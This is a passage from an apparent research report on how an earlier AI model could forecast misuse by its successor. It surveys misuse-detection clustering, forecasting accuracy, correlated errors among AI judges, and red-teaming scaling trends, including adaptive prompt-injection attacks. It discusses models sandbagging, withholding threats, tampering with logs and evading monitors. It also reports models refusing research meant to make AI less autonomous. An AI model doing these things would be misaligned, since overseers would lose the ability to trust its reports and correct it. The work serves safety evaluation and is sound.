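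Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. The two models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. On one benchmark, the estimate was furthest off when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as N+1 would be. Accuracy also depended heavily on knowing the agents' names, and a panel would have read nothing about an unreleased model.

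### Finding patterns nobody searched for

Once customers are using N+1, staff can look for misuse in their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A model writes a short summary of each conversation. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and uses the numbers to group the summaries. A model then names each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy, with broad headings such as "writing" at the top and particular tasks at the bottom. Staff can browse the result without first deciding what to look for. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

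The system found patterns that were invisible in any single conversation. In one group, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Accounts in another group all used the same complex prompt to obtain sexual role-play.

Anthropic also used the system to check its safety filters. A model rated how worrying each conversation was, and staff looked for groups of conversations where the ratings differed from the filters' results. The filters often missed sexual material when a user asked Claude to translate it, and they flagged harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer in October 2024, it ran the system on those conversations because it expected that it had missed some risks.

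Nobody had searched for these patterns, but spam and sexual content were familiar kinds of abuse. The method also needs many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. The method could therefore reveal a new type of fraud after dozens of criminals had started using it, but would probably miss a single customer who used N+1 to plan a catastrophic attack.

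More recent evidence comes from reports on misuse that companies have stopped. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot, an AI-powered shop for stolen payment cards and services that create false identities, all of which use new tools to commit familiar crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic credits both automated safeguards and human investigators with finding them, so the total does not show how many an AI system would have found alone.

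These reports can also show when a risk model is outdated. Murray and colleagues sorted attackers by skill and left out combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Less than a year later, in September 2026, CyberScoop reported that, according to Anthropic, AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. Hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure is now one of the combinations the staff would most want to examine.

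### Predictions made in advance

People have tried to name misuses before they happen. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on a 2017 Oxford workshop and considered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to let more people carry out existing attacks and to make new ones possible, including impersonation with synthetic voices, automated hacking and swarms of thousands of small drones.

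The 2018 predictions were right about several broad areas. Cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns all appear in Anthropic's 2026 report, and the spread of advanced hacking to less skilled people is close to what they described. The timing was less accurate for hacking by general-purpose AI. The five-year period they covered ended in early 2023, and in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the problems in Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the ransomware study. The 2018 summary of threats also leaves out biological misuse and the copying of one company's model by another, which are both in Anthropic's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies that Anthropic accuses of such copying. The 2018 predictions are hard to score overall because a heading as broad as "automated hacking" would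 fit many different events.

Forecasts with numbers are easier to check, and two about biology were wrong in opposite directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The median expert also estimated that this ability would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

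The other forecast was about people working in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

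| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but in the trial it made no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. AI may still have helped. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a combined analysis estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

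The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly a model will pass a test and still overestimate what people will do with the model. The cyber risk models also estimate real harm from test scores. This is probably more reliable for hacking, which happens on computers, than for laboratory work, but a criminal's income also depends on whether victims pay and whether the police make arrests.

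Some forecasts about AI and cybercrime will be difficult to score even after the forecast period ends. A GovAI survey of experts, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found that the estimated chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if AI able to build such worms was widely available. The year's events can test that higher estimate only if such AI was in fact widely available. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts expected cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. But losses reported by the FBI doubled in three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a 52% difference could easily have causes other than AI progress.

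People made all these forecasts. AI systems have no comparable record of predicting misuse. Simulated experts closely matched human experts, but that is weak evidence that AI systems would predict misuse well, because human experts were often wrong.

### Writing the question

Like other forecasts, the risk models cover only what someone has thought to ask about. Murray and colleagues built their scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Five levels of attacker, four groups of targets and seven kinds of attack would give 140 combinations, and human experts could study only a few of them. Simulated experts are cheap enough to study them all, which would at least keep people from discarding a combination too early.

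The formula is hard to apply to a misuse that nobody has attempted, because the number of attackers is zero and someone has to invent a starting value. Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new threats would need a different method.

N can write the questions by turning a vague worry into one with a date and a test for the answer, such as whether police in any country will report a certain fraud by June. This saves the staff work but doesn't identify new threats. Questions generated from news reports also start from events someone has already noticed. Usage data may be a better source. If a group of conversations doubles in size every week and fits no known kind of abuse, N could propose several explanations and write a question to distinguish between them. The staff would then be forecasting something nobody had named, although at least a few customers would already be doing it.

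Researchers would need to test a system that writes questions the same way as one that lists threats, by comparing its questions with the misuses that later occur.

### When a warning gives people ideas

A published prediction of misuse can help the people it warns about. Brundage and colleagues recommended assessing the risks of publication in sensitive research areas and sometimes sharing results only with selected people. An advisory board weighed those risks before authorising publication of the laboratory trial.

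Deciding whether to publish is easier for past misuse than for predicted misuse, because at least one criminal already knows the method. Anthropic says it stopped each operation in its 2026 report, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. But a report can still describe an attack clearly enough for a skilled reader to copy while leaving out the technical traces that defenders need to recognise it.

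Warning about a misuse is riskier when nobody has tried it, because the warning may be the first description of it. If N produces hundreds of such descriptions, the threat list becomes worth stealing. But if the developer keeps the list secret, outsiders cannot check the forecasts, and the developer could later mention only the ones that came true. To address this, the developer could give the dated list to an independent auditor, who could later publish how many entries had come true without describing the rest.

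## Do AI assistants share the blind spots of the systems they study?

In the ransomware study, a language model played five security experts, and four of them misread the same question in the same way. Anyone who saw only that the experts agreed would have trusted the answer too much. The staff run this risk whenever they use one AI system to add to or check the work of another. The size of the risk depends on error correlation, which is how strongly two systems tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

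### Measuring shared mistakes

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that allows for this, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

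$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

Each model gives a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from those probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement between two independent models whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option, and m is the number of options.

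Suppose two models answer questions with four options and are always certain of their answers. They choose the same wrong option on 5% of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 5%. They agree on 90% of questions and their expected agreement is 81.3%, so CAPA is about 0.46. CAPA would be zero for independent models and 1 for identical models that are always certain.

Models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend after allowing for developer and, where known, size. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer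 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for today's models or for open-ended work.

Shared mistakes also distort scoring. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for accuracy weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

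Kim and colleagues show that a judge also underrates models that are more accurate than itself, because it marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. If N scores the plans that N+1 writes in a test, it may therefore mistake a workable attack for a blunder.

### What another opinion is worth

The staff could ask 30 AI forecasters for an estimate and take the average. If all the estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation r, then n of them are worth only as much as this number of independent estimates:

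$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Thirty estimates count as 30 independent ones if they are uncorrelated, and as only one if they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation r is above zero, the effective number of estimates cannot exceed 1/r, however many forecasters the staff add.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The study collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

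Debate made the agents agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the error its members shared had hardly changed. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not identify the cause of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of it. Similar training texts are one possible cause.

Larger models from different companies do only slightly better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Across three sets of questions, the figure was 2.2 to 2.5 for the models and 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. When all nine models agreed on a question in the first set, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same ability would almost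 never have been wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) counts ten judges as 3.5 independent ones.

Adding a model from a different family helps more than rewording the prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Large families can also outvote a better model. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Giving each family one vote corrected the majority's answer on about a quarter of these questions.

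AI models also seem to share blind spots when they make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was just as high when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

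Some of that 0.77 comes from the unpredictability of the events rather than a shared failure of reasoning. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who correctly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people is reliable only if the earlier research measured people's errors the same way, on similarly unpredictable events.

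Spiro also found that errors in human forecasts made before the release of ChatGPT varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people, so the staff and N could miss the same threats. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the correlation for later human forecasts was −0.28.

### Likeness that comes from the test

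Models can appear to share a gap in knowledge because of how researchers test them. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions four times, with the options in a different order each time. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their general ability would explain. The largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer and had little to do with the content of the questions. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order.

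Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. The remaining pattern was barely distinguishable from chance and came mostly from a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates. When Ali tested single models repeatedly, such patterns appeared only if all the questions in a round used the same random seed or the same worked examples.

This result doesn't refute the work on shared mistakes, because Ali studied which questions models fail together, whereas Kim and colleagues studied whether two models choose the same wrong answer. But it is a reason for the staff to vary the prompt and the order of any examples before concluding that two assistants share a blind spot.

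The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of these questions, the key was mistaken or more than one answer was correct. If every assistant names a threat missing from the experts' reference list, the staff should check the list first.

### Pooling lists instead of voting

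The effective number applies when the assistants' answers, such as severity ratings or probabilities, are averaged or put to a vote. A threat list works differently because one assistant can add a threat without the others' agreement.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a majority vote can miss. When several of the 15 models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and without the answer key nobody could have known which model to believe. The staff have the same difficulty with a pooled threat list, but when they can check a threat by running a test, an assistant that is usually outvoted is still worth consulting.

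It also helps to know which assistants are likely to fail separately. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Answers that take up much less space compressed together than separately share patterns of wording and order. They removed the similarity that came only from using the same characters, then measured how often each pair of models made the same mistakes on other tests. On a scale where zero is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

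Differences in meaning did not predict shared failure in the same way, since the corresponding figures were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. So two assistants whose ideas look varied may still make the same mistakes. Measuring this requires only a sample of each model's answers, so the staff could use it to choose a second assistant without access to model weights.

### Likeness to the target and likeness among assistants

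Suppose 100 harmful strategies would work in N+1's environment. N+1 can think of 80 of them, and N can think of 60. The staff should worry about the strategies that N+1 can think of and N cannot.

If what N can think of is independent of what N+1 can think of, N will miss 40% of the 80, or 32. A second assistant that is just as good and independent of both would miss 40% of those 32, leaving about 13. A second assistant identical to N would miss all 32.

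If N instead resembles N+1 so closely that all 60 of its strategies are among N+1's 80, N misses only 20. N is no more capable than before, but it no longer generates strategies that N+1 would never generate.

| Assistants | Missed out of the target's 80 |
|---|---|
| One, independent of the target | 32 |
| Two identical ones, independent of the target | 32 |
| Two, independent of the target and of each other | 13 |
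| One that thinks only of strategies the target also thinks of | 20 |
| Two like that, otherwise independent of each other | 5 |

The staff therefore want assistants that resemble N+1 but differ from one another. These aims partly conflict, because two models that closely resemble N+1 will usually resemble each other. N is a natural first choice because it is the previous model from the same developer, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more mistakes. The second could be a model from another company. These choices are a guess, because two models that make the same mistakes in exams may still propose different attacks.

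For other jobs, resembling the target is a disadvantage. A scorer that resembles N+1 will tend to accept N+1's mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers gains more if the two make different mistakes. The staff may therefore want a model similar to N+1 to list threats and a less similar one to score N+1's tests.

### Does a model predict itself best?

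If similarity to the target helps, the best assistant for predicting N+1 might be N+1 itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character. They also trained other models to predict the first model's answers, using the same records of its behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for another model predicting GPT-4o. But the models failed when the prediction depended on a long answer, and they had no advantage in predicting their own tendency to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

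This advantage may come from similarity between models instead of self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. The study asked each model which sentence was better, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to each sentence. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict, even compared with a version that differed only in its random starting point.

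*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an interpretation that fits both results. In this view, models predict themselves better than they predict others because they are predicting a system with the same learned concepts, but this does not show that they can observe their own processing.

In most studies of explanations, too, the target or a close relative explains the target best. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a copy of the target trained to explain the target's internal workings did so more accurately than other trained models, including more capable ones. The models' accuracy rose with their similarity to the target. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families. In one experiment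 in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, however, a stronger Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did.

For broad patterns of behaviour, which matter more to the staff, asking the target has no clear advantage. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked how often they would behave in a certain way. The models' answers correlated at 0.24 with their actual behaviour. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The average of the other models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.35 with the target's behaviour.

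The staff learn more by measuring a similar model than by asking either model. The other models' measured behaviour had predicted the target with a correlation of 0.53. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model to show one trait would change its other traits. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results, and running the same training on a different model gave a better prediction. Before N+1 exists, the staff could therefore learn more by testing what N does with a stray password than by asking N what N+1 would do with one.

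### Seeing a threat and not reporting it

A strategy may be missing from N's list because N didn't think of it, or because N thought of it and left it out. Suppose N can think of 48 of the 80 strategies open to N+1 but reports only 36. Of the 44 missing strategies, N left out 12 and couldn't think of 32. More runs or a more capable assistant may uncover some of the 32, but they won't recover the 12 if N has a lasting reason to leave them out.

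Blandfort and Pawar found signs of such a gap that could arise without any plan to deceive. On one test of harmful behaviour under pressure, models denied that they would ever misbehave. When asked about AI agents in general, they distinguished riskier situations from safer ones, so they had relevant knowledge that the question about themselves did not bring out. Across six tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation predicted that they would misbehave 15 percentage points less often than a generic agent. The staff should therefore ask N how a capable coding agent could cause harm, and avoid asking N+1 how it would do so itself.

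Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) notes that leading models can do this on selected tasks when told to, and that methods for detecting it remain underdeveloped. One method comes from tests for patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on questions with two options will get about half of them right, so someone who gets only 20% right on a long test must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But when the small models in the study were told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The staff also can't apply the method to a threat list, because there is no chance score to compare it with.

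The UK AI Security Institute looked for a more serious form of withholding, in which a model quietly does its work badly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. The models had to monitor or change the behaviour of an AI system, sometimes the model itself. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example when the research aimed to make models less autonomous.

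An open refusal does less damage than a quiet omission because the staff can see it and give the task to another assistant. But in an automated run of thousands of prompts, nobody may notice that most of the refusals concern the same subject. The staff should count refusals by topic, or the pooled list will lack entries on the topics N declined to address.

Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. Models also sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in up to 36% of cases. A model that withheld effort in the test would have been easier to catch than one that left threats off a list, because the graders had a description of good work. Experiments that train models to hide an ability are only a partial substitute, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that the methods that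 work on those models might fail on a model with its own reasons to hide an ability.

A copy of N+1 would resemble it more closely than any other assistant could. But if N+1 has unintended aims, the copy has them too, and they may give it a reason to leave the strategies it would use out of its predictions. An assistant from another developer is less likely to share those aims, though it may have learned to refuse to discuss the same topics.

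The staff can check for some omissions by asking N how a dishonest human contractor with N+1's access could cause harm, then asking the same question about N+1. If N lists tampering with the logs for the contractor but never for N+1, N can identify the threat but has either left it out or wrongly predicted that N+1 would not do it. In either case, the staff can add log tampering to the list for N+1.

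## How does success fall as the capability gap grows?

An assistant that reports every threat it can think of may still be too weak for the job. The staff want to know how quickly it becomes less useful as the capability gap between it and the models it studies grows. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measures this for one task, getting past another model's safeguards.

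### Six hundred pairs of models

In each pair, one model (the attacker) tried to get the other (the target) to answer harmful requests it should refuse. The attackers imitated human red-teamers. The study covered more than 600 pairs, with 29 targets of different families, sizes and abilities. Panfilov and colleagues measured success as the share of test requests on which the target's safeguards failed, and ability as the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics.

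More capable models were better attackers, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The most successful attackers also tended to score well on the social-science parts of the exam, which suggests that they succeeded partly by persuasion. The result may therefore not apply to prediction, because a model that is good at persuading N+1 to misbehave may be no better at working out what N+1 would do unprompted.

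The first version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, appeared in May 2025 with somewhat fewer pairs. The later title replaces "laws" with "trends", which suits the evidence because there are some clear exceptions.

### Working out the curve

Raw scores are a poor measure of a gap between two strong models. Going from 0.95 to 0.98 looks like a small step, but it cuts the number of mistakes by more than half. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used log-odds. A model that scores 0.8 gets four questions right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4. If a is the attacker's score, t the target's score and s the rate of success, the fitted line is

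$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=1.73\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-0.79$$

When the two models are equally able, the bracket is zero and s is about 31%, so the target usually wins. To succeed half the time, the attacker needs odds about 1.6 times the target's. Each time the target's odds double, the attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of about 3.3.

Suppose an attacker scores 0.898, a well-known estimate of how human experts would do on MMLU, the exam MMLU-Pro was developed from.

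| Target's score | Gap in log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +2.18 | 95% |
| 0.70 | +1.33 | 82% |
| 0.85 | +0.44 | 49% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.98 | −1.72 | 2% |

These rates form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the capability gap. A much stronger attacker nearly always succeeds and a much weaker one rarely does, so a small change in the gap makes little difference in either case. Success changes fastest in between, so a developer whose best tester is roughly as capable as the new model should expect the tester's success rate to drop noticeably if the next model is more capable than that tester.

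Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed ability, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. The table fits that conclusion if people attack about as well as a model with the same exam score, which is a large assumption. Even at a 2% success rate, a search over 1,000 requests would still give the staff about 20 failures to study and repair.

### What the curve leaves out

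The attackers had a target they could query, and researchers had already decided which requests it should refuse. Model N has neither advantage when it lists threats from a system that doesn't exist yet, so we can't use the curve to forecast N's coverage. Coverage might fall faster than the curve because N gets no feedback, or more slowly because writing down "N+1 could switch off the logs" doesn't require N to outwit anybody.

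Benchmark scores are also a rough proxy for the ability to resist an attack. Early models in Meta's Llama family didn't fit the trend, presumably because resistance depends on a model's training as well as its knowledge. The proxy gets worse near the top of the scale. If the exam's answer key were wrong on 3% of questions, a model that answered everything correctly would score 0.97, and the row for 0.98 would not correspond to any real level of ability.

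*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) supports part of this account with tests on current models. It studied prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. The researchers built 100 scenarios and gave the attackers arbitrary, often harmless goals, such as tricking an agent that was booking a tutoring session into recording someone's vital signs. Harmless goals give a cleaner measure of whether an agent fell for the trick, because an agent that recognises a dangerous request may refuse it even after being fooled.

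Every target's resistance dropped significantly when the attacker was more capable, as the earlier study would predict. The targets' own ability predicted their resistance less well. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, three models with public weights, do well on standard benchmarks but showed remarkably little resistance. General ability seems to improve a model's attacks more reliably than its defenses. The attacks were of a different kind from those in the earlier study, and Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that surround Gemini in normal use, so this is not a replication. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the effect of attacker ability was specific to models from early 2025.

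### Safe target or weak tester?

If N attacks N+1 and succeeds 3% of the time, we can't tell from that rate alone whether N+1 is very safe or N is a poor attacker.

Prompt injection has already misled researchers in this way. Kurakin and colleagues recount that by mid-2025 fixed, prewritten attacks had stopped working on leading models. That autumn, other researchers let a language model adapt its attacks to each defence, and success against twelve popular defences rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. The defences were the same as before. A year later the pattern seemed to be repeating itself: attacks that people had written for a public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, but the AI attackers in the new study could still reliably find ones that worked. (Part of that contrast may come from the harmless goals.)

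*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested hand-written versions of several published attacks on AI agents against leading models, and none of the 40 attempts succeeded. One of the original methods had succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o. The newer models probably are more resistant, since they held out even when the researchers stripped down the models' instructions. But the 98% came from an attacker trained by trial and error, and a hand-written imitation leaves out that training, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more resistant the newer models are. The sample is also small. If the true success rate were 7%, 40 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20.

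*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) makes the reverse comparison, with one target and several testers. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into the system in 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, though the system was equally unsafe each time. GPT-4o-mini took a different route in 98 of its 100 runs, so it was the better choice for finding many ways in, despite its lower success rate. Some of Claude's runs failed because the provider's servers were overloaded, which would have made the target look safer for a reason unrelated to either model.

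Results for a single model, such as GPT-5.6, can vary widely between tests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in scenarios from a 2025 competition, and none of the competition's human-written attacks worked. In tests with GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which OpenAI had kept out of training, and with unfamiliar kinds of task, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Scoring errors explain some of those failures, but the figure below 4% is still the least informative about new attackers, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

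Researchers who study measurement are sceptical of such comparisons in general. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety, and concludes that the conditions for a valid comparison are rarely met. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) separates the gaps in evidence that more data can close from those it can't. With more runs, the staff can measure more precisely how often N succeeds, but not how often a better attacker would.

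The staff can partly separate the two explanations by varying the tester. Suppose N+1 scores 0.95, and they attack it with three models that score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The fitted line predicts success rates of about 3%, 5% and 11%. A rise like that suggests that the testers' capability is limiting the success rate, and the line predicts 31% for an attacker as capable as N+1. A developer who had used only the weakest tester would have understated the risk tenfold. If all three rates were about 3%, the staff could be more confident in the target, though the three testers might be missing the same weakness. The staff can check for that by planting a known flaw in a copy of N+1 and seeing whether any tester finds it.

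### Making up for a weaker tester

The simplest remedy is to try more often. At a gap where each round succeeds on 2.3% of requests (the unrounded figure for a target at 0.98), about 16 independent rounds would bring total success back to the 31% of an even match. But the rounds may not be independent, and if every round succeeds on the same 2.3% of requests, the 15 extra rounds add nothing. Real targets fall somewhere between these cases. For example, a small Llama model answered many more harmful requests once researchers had put each one to it thousands of times.

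Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made many separate attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt and could learn from it before making the next. For the same number of queries to the target, the second attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries, even though neither attacker had become more capable as measured by benchmarks.

Specialised training can improve a model's attacks further. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained it against a range of defending models that were also improving. On ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 kept pace on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In the competition scenarios, GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it had to produce an attack without testing it, and GPT-Red beat both by a wide margin. An exam score would have been of little use in predicting that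 difference. GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning that turns a raw GPT-5 model into a finished product.

Training can also narrow the range of attacks an attacker tries. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on one small class of attacks. Training against many defenders pushed attackers to look for each defender's particular weakness, and the attacks they found didn't always work on other models. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. Training is therefore likely to help most with failures that resemble those it covered, while the staff need help with threats nobody has identified yet.

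Practice on a simulation may help with a target the staff can't yet test. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and a simulation to rehearse on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A simulation of N+1 would be much harder to build, because the staff don't know how N+1 will think. The result is more encouraging for the parts of the problem they can copy, such as the servers and permissions N+1 will have.

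Once N+1 exists, its developer also has access that outsiders lack. Software can use a model's weights to calculate, rather than guess, which changes would improve an attack. Kurakin and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that such methods are less effective on larger and newer models, so this advantage may shrink as the gap grows. OpenAI often gave GPT-Red partial access, in the form of the probabilities that the target assigned to pieces of text. The most ambitious use of access would be to predict a stronger model's behaviour from its internal activity.

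### Predicting a stronger model's actions

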